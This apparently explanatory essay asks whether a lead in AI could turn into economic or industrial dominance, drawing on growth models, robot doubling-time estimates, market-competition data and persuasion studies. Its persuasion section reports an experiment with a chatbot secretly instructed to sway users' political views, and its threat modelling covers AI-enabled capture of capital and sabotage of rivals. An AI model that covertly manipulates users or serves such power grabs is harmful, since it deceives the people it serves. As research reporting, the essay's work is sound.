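Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have had an advantage of 3.6 percentage points a year across American private business since 1950. If that advantage continues, economic growth rises only from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, the advantage is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential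 tasks always need people. As in Davidson's growth formula, the infinity marks where the model breaks down.

Even a few tasks that machines could never do would limit long-run growth. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but could never do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold at a *σ* of 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient through the night.

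Their paper's best evidence for weak links is that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3 percent to 3 percent since 2000, while computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen, as in the bottom row of the table. Most studies of labour and capital in general also put the elasticity below 1. But they do not measure whether an AI that plans experiments could replace laboratory equipment, and that elasticity might be quite different.

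The growth forecasts are less reliable. Jones and Tonetti estimated what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each period by asking ChatGPT to research long lists of tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also describe their numbers as preliminary. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, for instance, quotes 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario, several points higher than in the March draft.

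Its author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Growth figures will not settle the disagreement soon, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will.

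Their model also supports the argument about physical limits less directly than it may seem to, because its weak links are tasks that need human labour. If a robot learns to rewire buildings, that task stops being a weak link, even though the copper wire still has to come from a mine. The model does not include the time a cell takes to divide. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on how soon machines can do manual work, while Kelly's argument would apply even if robots did all of it.

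### From a good model to a changed workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people and organisations will slow AI down as much as physical processes will. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large changes, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention (developing new AI methods) from innovation (turning those methods into useful products). People then have to adopt the products, and firms have to reorganise around them. Faster invention does little to speed up these later steps. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but a hospital that buys a product based on that model still has to train staff, connect the product to patient records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

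Progress is slowest where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. A tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed good at detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One sign it had learned to look for was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly picking up what doctors already knew.

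Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely gather data by putting large numbers of unproven cars on the road. Companies also leave much of what they need to know unwritten, such as which supplier always delivers late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn this kind of knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

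Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to the essay, raises the possibility that AI will not need so much practice. An AI that became superhuman at programming might learn general skills, such as planning and keeping track of a long project, that carry over to other fields. This is a serious objection to the idea that every advance must wait for the last one to reach the workplace. An AI company might also start its own businesses instead of persuading existing ones to change. It would still have to find out about late suppliers and would need the same licences and safety tests as any other company.

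Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is too old to describe late 2026, but it shows that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. They cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a September 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out.

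In the restatement, they also say they do not expect AI progress to stall. They think AI's effects will be slow even if models keep improving quickly, and that an AI able to improve itself would not remove the main obstacles, because those lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They have also changed their minds about why AI seems to be spreading so fast. They had dismissed this impression as an illusion, but now think it has a real cause, since new AI features reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this has made AI spread slightly faster.

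In *AI as Normal Technology*, a May essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. If that is right, and economic effects take decades, a leader has very little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

The same essay makes an exception for misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank does not have to retrain the bank's staff or wait for a regulator. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the working-paper version of his essay, Jones (2026) similarly warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. A company or government trying to get ahead could therefore act much faster by sabotaging its rivals than by building something, although sabotage would not give it any more factories.

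## The case that software could reshape physical production quickly

A company that wants to change the physical world with AI can start with existing factories and the several billion people who can already work with their hands. A digital intelligence could earn money by writing software or designing products, pay a contract manufacturer to make the products, and improve the programs that run other people's machines. If a machine shop takes ten minutes to cut a pump housing and better software reduces that to eight, the shop can make 25 percent more housings a day on the same machine. The AI company could charge for some of that gain within weeks.

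Robots could start the same way, with existing machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. They stayed in narrow jobs because they could not see or plan, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have steered mechanical arms by remote control since the late 1940s, at first to handle radioactive material, which shows that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled work. Binder expects an AI that could do every remote job to be a competent operator too, because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require a good sense of how objects fit and move. That seems plausible for slow, careful work but less certain for jobs that depend on touch. His examples of what robots can now do with the new training methods are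 folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

### From directed workers to robots that build robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the change to begin with AI directing human workers. People doing manual jobs would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch, advise them and coordinate the whole site. They estimate the gain in output by multiplying three numbers. Advice from AI might double the output of an average worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple output again, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. The number of manual workers might also double as people leave office jobs that AI can do. The product is 12, which they round to 10. In the forum version, they expect this increase within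 a few years.

Ten is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the calculation counts some of the gain twice, and twice as many welders would need twice as many welding machines. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses a measure that accounts for machines and materials as well as labour. On that measure, an American plant that outperforms 90 percent of its industry produces only about 50 percent more than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, since the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. But even doubling the output of existing factories would be extraordinary, and it wouldn't require building anything first.

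The second stage begins when robots can do all the manual work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The key quantity is then the doubling time of physical capital, which is how long a stock of machines, buildings and robots takes to produce another stock of equal size. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, and both give about a year with today's physical technology.

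They first look at existing factories. American manufacturing adds about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital it uses, so if it made only more of the same capital, the stock would double in about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, but they think factories without people would more than make up for that by running day and night. Much better management might make the process two to four times faster still.

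Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as the average person would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets six months from a similar calculation. However, the robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if a factory has the capacity to build it. Today's price includes a small share of the cost of a factory that may last ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, manufacturers would have to keep building factories, and each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. They therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and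 managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

These are loose estimates. The note's summary gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years", and the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes a booming robot industry from robots that reproduce, because ordinary manufacturing could produce enormous numbers of androids without any of them making another. The paper calculates that androids would have to increase by 73.5 percent a year from 2025 to match the number of people by 2050, which means doubling about every 15 months for 25 years. They could become economically important much sooner if each produced more than a person does.

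Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as factories gain experience. When a robot becomes half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed that pattern, the first three doublings might each take a year, the next three might each take six months, and the next three might each take three months. The number of robots would grow eightfold in three years, 64-fold in four and a half, and 512-fold in five and a quarter. But past cost reductions also depended on years of research and on learning which designs wore out early, and there would be little time for either if the number of robots doubled every three months.

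The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can absorb material faster. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the examples of duckweed, which can double in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which takes less than ten minutes. These organisms show that physics allows very fast copying. But a fruit fly only has to copy itself, using food that something else has grown, and it cannot make a steel beam or a computer chip. On the other hand, an industry can take a loss now to build infrastructure that allows faster growth later, which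 evolution cannot do.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Comparing the value of factories with the value of their output does not show whether the factories could make everything they need. To find out, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The growth rate would be easy to calculate if the economy's only product were a machine that makes machines. If 100 machines made 90 new ones a year and ten wore out, the stock would grow by 80 percent. With 400 industries, Binder has to find the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate without any running short of an input. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate.

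The table shows the result for factories that run around the clock, with robots and AI doing all the work but no other new technology. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers that replace workers | 10.5 months |
| Mining becomes harder and industry replaces fossil fuels | 12 months |
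| Construction and deliveries take time | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Robots make little difference because they are cheap compared with the rest of industry. The economists Trammell and Korinek support the central idea, finding that machines that can copy themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research alone might not.

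However, no existing economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of American output and would need to reach about 17 percent. Binder has modelled the conversion and expects electricity generation, which grows relatively slowly, to double about four years after full automation begins and again two years later. That would be very fast for a national economy but slow compared with an AI provider's lead of a few months.

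Production methods could also change. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds doubling times of four to eight months using only methods that exist or once existed. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. Machines can be cheaper and wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the whole stock doubles every few months. Some old methods also become attractive again once labour is almost free. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. An engineer who commented on the essay estimated that a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its normal size could copy itself in about five weeks and later build full-sized machines.

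Solar power might expand faster still with more advanced technology. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes panels that last one year instead of 25 and use very little material. Binder estimates that the power system could then double in ten days to a month, even allowing for transmission lines, factories and delays. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also acknowledges that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might take longer to double than the power system.

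### From $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, Davidson uses doubling times to assess whether one company could come to own more than half of the world's physical capital. In his scenario, the company already has a monopoly on the best AI and must reach that share before a rival catches up. He puts everybody else's productive capital at about $400 trillion, which would take centuries to buy even at $1 trillion a year. Davidson therefore assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months for that capital to copy itself. If it doubles every month, the company ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

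To pass $400 trillion, the company needs log₂ 400 doublings, or about 8.6.

| Doubling time | Time to pass $400 trillion | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Under nine months | $512 trillion |
| Three months | 26 months | $8 trillion |
| Six months | 4.3 years | $2.8 trillion |
| One year | 8.6 years | $1.7 trillion |

Starting with more money helps little. A company that starts with $4 trillion needs only two fewer doublings than one that starts with $1 trillion, so at one doubling a year it would still need 6.6 years.

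Davidson said he would bet against monthly doubling soon after AI matched people, and expected each doubling to take about a year. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, so he raised his estimate for the whole scenario. Binder's estimates of the doubling time with existing production methods range from four to 14 months, which would mean a wait of three to ten years. The company would therefore need new physical technology almost at once, as well as better AI.

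The calculation also assumes that the company's capital can copy itself. Data centres do not make the cement needed to build more data centres, so Anthropic's commitments of nearly $1 trillion for computing would not count as this kind of capital. Davidson's company would need mines, steel mills, chip plants and robot factories in the right proportions, or suppliers that could grow as fast as it did.

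Supplies of land, energy and ore would also have to keep pace. In the ninth month alone, the company would add $256 trillion of capital, well over half of everything the rest of the world owned at the start. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, metals are unlikely to run out soon, but a fourfold expansion of the economy with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil. Regulators would have to grant permits almost instantly, and Binder's faster estimates leave out regulatory delays. The government would also have to let a private company acquire enough industry to arm itself, although Davidson thinks the government would have very strong security reasons to intervene.

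The company's share would stop rising once rivals had equally good AI and their capital began doubling just as fast. If its capital doubled every month and it had a six-month lead, it would have $64 trillion by then, about 14 percent of the total. With a three-month lead, it would have $8 trillion, or 2 percent. Either amount would make it by far the richest company in history without giving it control of the economy. A country starts with much more. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start over an equal rival means four times the output.

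Davidson also considers whether a leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by capturing most of the rest, even if others later matched its technology. Davidson is unsure whether being first would let a country take more than its share.

### Supply chains and the people who own them

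A robot contains motors, bearings, magnets, sensors and chips, each made by companies with their own suppliers. If one of several thousand steps cannot expand, it eventually holds back the rest. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be very hard because new plants take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long delays by building more plants at once. That works if money can relieve the shortage, but less well if only a few teams know how to build an essential machine. Binder conceded that his tables might hide such a problem inside a larger industry.

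Some tasks might also still need people. Binder thinks this would matter less than it seems, because workers displaced from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Jones and Tonetti found only a 3.6-fold gain for the same share of tasks, but their formula gives that number when the labour on the remaining tasks stays the same. Binder's answer is better over several years, because people would have time to retrain, but a company with a six-month lead could not turn many office workers into electricians in that time.

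The owners of factories and mines can also bargain. If several providers sell equally good AI, the owners can keep most of the profit it adds, like the law firm in the earlier example, but a single provider could demand nearly all of it. Davidson raises the possibility that American AI companies could use their earnings to buy up most of the world's physical capital over time, and could tell their AI not to help foreign customers copy the technology. A monopolist could also threaten to design a substitute for whatever a factory makes. But substitutes take time to build, and a factory owner who expects a second provider within six months may do best to wait rather than accept a harsh offer.

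### Influence without factories

Permits, loans and contracts depend on people, so an unusually persuasive AI could remove some of these obstacles without building anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a conversation about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

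The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Its replies normally averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it seems to have won largely by making more factual claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by 21 pence. But the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

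Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for four weeks and then another eight. In the second period, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects would shift a vote on the policy by about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

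Much of the difference comes from how much argument people read. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to discuss a policy at length. The secretly persuasive chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity does not explain the whole difference, because users whose conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds any more than the rest. Timing probably mattered too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening within the last day, the hidden effect was 0.099 standard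 deviations, nearly three times the average but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

A provider that secretly tried to sway the public would therefore change few minds, and it might lose customers, since users of the persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. One percentage point could still decide a close election. But a company that wants to build factories mainly has to convince particular officials, landowners and lenders, and it can argue with them openly and at length, the conditions under which AI did best. Neither study tested such decisions. A mayor considering a new power plant has months to reconsider and far more at stake than a £1 bonus. The plant's opponents can also use AI, unless the AI's provider has told it not to argue their side, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that providers could gain influence this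 way.

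## How long do leads last in today's AI market?

A company that wanted to use its AI to gain a large share of the world's factories would need to stay ahead for years, unless physical production sped up enormously. No provider has kept the best model for nearly that long. Leads in sales and customers have lasted longer, and a company can invest the income from them in assets that outlast its model.

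*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) recommends that regulators track several indicators together, including how often firms change rank, how easily customers switch and who has access to scarce inputs. This is good advice for AI, because the indicators often support different conclusions.

### The AI economic frontier

In its brief on AI markets, the OECD tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best quality that a buyer can get at each price. Suppose model A scores 60 on a quality index and costs $10 per million tokens, model B also scores 60 but costs $4, and model C scores 40 and costs $1. B and C are on the frontier, but A is not, because B is just as good for less money. If a new model then scores 65 and costs $3, B drops off the frontier, but C stays because no cheaper model is as good.

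The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and each developer typically stayed there for only a few months. Large technology companies and younger companies specializing in AI, from the United States and China, have reached the frontier. The number of companies developing language models for work such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

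Buyers clearly have more good options than they did in 2023. But a weak model can be on the frontier if it is cheap enough, so the eight developers there may not all be able to build the best model. A company that drops off the frontier may also lose little business, because customers who have built their software around its model may not switch for a small saving.

The OECD also calculates a quality-adjusted price index, which fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so the price of a given quality roughly halved each year. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, because the lowest price drops as soon as one company undercuts the rest, while an index covers many models.

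Customers' bills did not fall as much as token prices. The average price software developers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025 because they kept moving to better models. AI agents also use far more tokens for each task, which the OECD notes could make AI more expensive to use even as tokens get cheaper. Falling prices make a lead in any one model less valuable over time, but a company that keeps releasing better models can still charge as much as before.

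### Turnover among business users

Demirer and colleagues studied two services that give other companies' software access to AI models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models through a single interface. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which in the period they studied offered mainly OpenAI's models and some open-weight ones.

One way to measure a lead is to track which model scores highest on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From the spring of 2024, Anthropic and Google also led for short periods, and the top position has since changed more often, usually after smaller improvements.

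Usage on OpenRouter changed just as quickly. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent in early 2025. Google then overtook it and reached just over 40 percent by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most-used models in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

Much of this turnover, however, was between models from the same company. In programming, Claude 3.7 took the lead from Claude 3.5 and then lost it to Claude 4, so Anthropic replaced its own product both times. New versions of Claude Sonnet drew most of their use from older versions of Sonnet and little from competitors' models. A model may therefore lead for only a few months while its maker keeps the same customers for much longer.

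A provider can also dominate one kind of work without dominating the whole market. On OpenRouter, the concentration index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, but much lower for all uses combined. If one company did all the translation and another did all the programming, each category would score 10,000, but the two categories combined would score 5,000 if they were equally large.

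On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with alternatives rather than relying on several models. The figures do not show how many firms changed provider, since a firm that used two models may have bought both from OpenAI.

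Most businesses probably switch less easily than OpenRouter's customers do. Those customers are mostly young companies that make apps, nearly half of their recent usage was for programming, and they had chosen a service designed to make switching easy. A bank that has spent a year checking one provider's security will switch more slowly. But some larger customers do switch. In October 2026, Parekh summarised a report in The Information that the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. According to the report, OpenAI was also offering discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank.

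Price competition of this kind seems to be new. Demirer and colleagues found that companies usually kept a closed model at its launch price for as long as they sold it, and competed mainly by releasing better models. Anthropic charges well above what it costs to serve its customers, so OpenAI has plenty of room to undercut it. If the discounts spread, a company with the best model may earn less from it even during the few months when it leads.

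*New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Craig Jones, 2026) also reports falling prices and frequent changes of leader. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, which would like regulators to believe the market is competitive, but its findings on these two points agree with the OECD's.

### Consumers leave, but OpenAI keeps its lead

The most detailed evidence about consumers comes from their payment cards. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) looks for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 114 billion transactions made by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. Its main analysis includes only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million people, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). Someone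 who uses a card less often than that probably has another card that the data don't include.

In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services, nearly always on a basic plan costing $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying a year later. At those rates, a provider would have to replace 550,000 to 800,000 subscribers a year to keep a million.

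Egan and colleagues say that many other subscription products keep more of their customers. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, compares the figures with business software, where the typical company keeps 91 percent of its revenue from existing customers each year. That comparison is rather unfair to the AI companies, because a firm that runs its payroll on a program would lose much more by cancelling than someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner.

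People switched more often around major model releases, so at least some of them were moving to better models. They also became less likely to pay for two services at once as each service became able to do more. For example, someone who once paid one company for writing and another for images may now need only one.

Egan and colleagues then built a model of demand to measure how closely the services compete. Many people who pay for Claude also pay for ChatGPT. They may like AI and want to try everything, or the two services may be complements, each more useful to someone who has the other. In that case, Anthropic can gain a customer without OpenAI losing one. To separate these explanations, Egan and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow, which uses repeated observations of the same people. People who like AI in general may pay for one service in the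 spring and another in the autumn, while people who find the services complementary will tend to pay for both in the same months.

The estimates show that people differ greatly in how much they value AI but care much less about which company provides it. They are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a second subscription adds little for someone who already has one. Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little power to raise prices and that consumers will receive much of the benefit.

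Another study suggests that consumers already do. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults how much they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the average answer was $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to about $172 billion a year, well above what Americans pay for these tools. But the median was $11.40, so more than half of users value a month of AI at less than a typical $20 subscription. This helps explain why so few people pay and so many cancel.

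Egan and colleagues make an exception for a provider whose quality rivals cannot match, because customers are so sensitive to quality that they would pay that provider more. Their data come from years when the leading models were becoming more alike. The results are therefore good evidence that a small lead brings little pricing power with consumers, but they are not evidence for or against the large lead that people who expect a single winner predict.

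Despite low retention, OpenAI has also kept most of the paying consumers. In April 2026, 2.4 percent of consumers paid OpenAI, while 0.5 percent paid Anthropic. Other card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show that the number of people paying for Claude grew by about 75 percent in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic remains far behind because it started from such a small base.

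A simple calculation shows how quickly a lead should shrink when customers leave this often. Suppose two providers share a market of fixed size, and one starts with 80 percent of the customers. Both keep the same fraction of their customers each year, and the new customers who replace those who leave split evenly between the two.

| Annual retention | Leader's share after one year | After two years | After three years |
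|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 45% | 64% | 56% | 53% |
| 91% | 77% | 75% | 73% |

At the retention rates Egan and colleagues found, the leader would lose almost all of its advantage within three years. OpenAI has sold ChatGPT subscriptions for longer than that, and more than four fifths of paying consumers still pay it, so it must be attracting most of the new and returning subscribers. According to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026), most people given a choice of AI tools still pick ChatGPT, with Gemini a strong second. Comscore (2026) also found that chatbot use is heavily concentrated on a few platforms. OpenAI's lead seems to depend on being the first name people think of. That advantage can last for years, but it does little to keep customers who have found something better.

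The card data leave out free users and anyone whose employer pays. Someone who cancels a Claude subscription counts as a lost customer even if they keep using the free version or get Claude through a new job. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers provided about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20 percent of Anthropic's, so the results cover most of OpenAI's business but only a small part of Anthropic's.

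App-store data suggest that the services compete less directly. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School, *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* follows seven AI assistants worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches usually coincided with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one leading assistant took users from another. The two findings could both be true, because a provider can grow without taking anyone's customers while millions of people are trying AI for the first time, and people can use several free apps at once. When there are fewer newcomers, companies will have to compete harder for one another's users.

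### Leads in quality and leads in sales

OpenAI's lead in sales was much steadier than its lead in model quality. It first lost the quality lead in the spring of 2024, but Anthropic did not pass it in sales until the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI regained the quality lead for a while in between with its o1 model, so customers were not sticking with a weaker product for all of those two years.

Anthropic's rise shows how fast a sales lead can disappear once it starts to shrink. The company's revenue rate grew about eightfold in the first ten months of 2026. Its lead in quality is less clear. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on Artificial Analysis's index, but Anthropic and OpenAI are level on Epoch AI's.

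The leading companies change places more often than newcomers join them. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 companies with models on OpenRouter in December 2025. Of these, 75 published their models' weights and the other ten kept their models closed, a number that had not changed since April. This fits the argument that entry costs limit the number of frontier providers. Open-weight developers are a few months behind the leaders and put pressure on their prices, but have not yet replaced them.

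### Concentration from chips to models

The market for AI models, measured by usage on OpenRouter, is less concentrated than the cloud and chip markets that supply it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI supply chain on the concentration index, mostly using market shares from 2025. The US threshold for a highly concentrated market on this index is 1,800.

| Layer | Largest share | Concentration index |
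|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, used in AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI processors | 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

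Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, but a firm with 86 percent of a market alone adds about 7,400 points to the index. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processor market in 2023 at 90 percent.

The leading AI providers all depend on TSMC and ASML, so the dominance of these two suppliers does not favour any one provider as long as they sell to everyone. When chips are scarce, however, whoever has reserved the most production can grow the fastest. A supplier can also do more damage by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If a metal makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price makes the chip less than 1 percent more expensive, but chipmakers can't make the chip at all if nobody will sell them the metal. Akimitsu's example is gallium, which comes almost entirely from China. In 2024, China banned its export to the United States.

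Akimitsu also measures concentration by counting the frontier models each organisation releases, using Epoch AI's data. By company, the index was only about 490 in 2025. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The two figures differ because many companies share a nationality. If five American and five Chinese companies each released one model, the index would be 1,000 by company and 5,000 by country.

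The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones released 68. That gives an index of about 4,040, still more than twice the threshold. A government could also end competition among its country's companies by merging them into a national project.

Model counts are a poor guide to who earns the money. Suppose four companies each release five models, but one earns 85 percent of the revenue and the others earn 5 percent each. The index is 2,500 when calculated from model counts and 7,300 when calculated from revenue. Alibaba's Qwen team and Google had each released more than 50 models by mid-2025, but offering a model in ten sizes does not make a company ten times as powerful. A sample with 164 "frontier" models in one year must include many that were some way behind the best.

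Usage shares can mislead in a similar way. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, and American models handled 33 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar quality. If the American models cost ten times as much per token, they would account for about 83 percent of spending with a third of the usage. Subscriptions are more concentrated than either measure of the model market in Akimitsu's paper. Even if OpenAI had only 60 percent of American consumers' AI subscriptions, that share alone would add 3,600 points to the index.

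### What could make customers stay

A person who leaves a chatbot today loses old conversations and perhaps some saved files. A personal agent would be harder to leave. To answer email, pay bills and book travel, it would need permission to use each account, and over time it would learn whom its user wants to hear from and which flights are too early. Someone who switched providers would have to grant those permissions again and put up with the new agent's mistakes while it learned.

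Lisa reports that in early 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Other companies can ask users for access to their Gmail, but Google controls how that access works. If such features raised annual retention from 45 to 91 percent, the leader in the earlier calculation would have 73 percent of customers after three years instead of 53.

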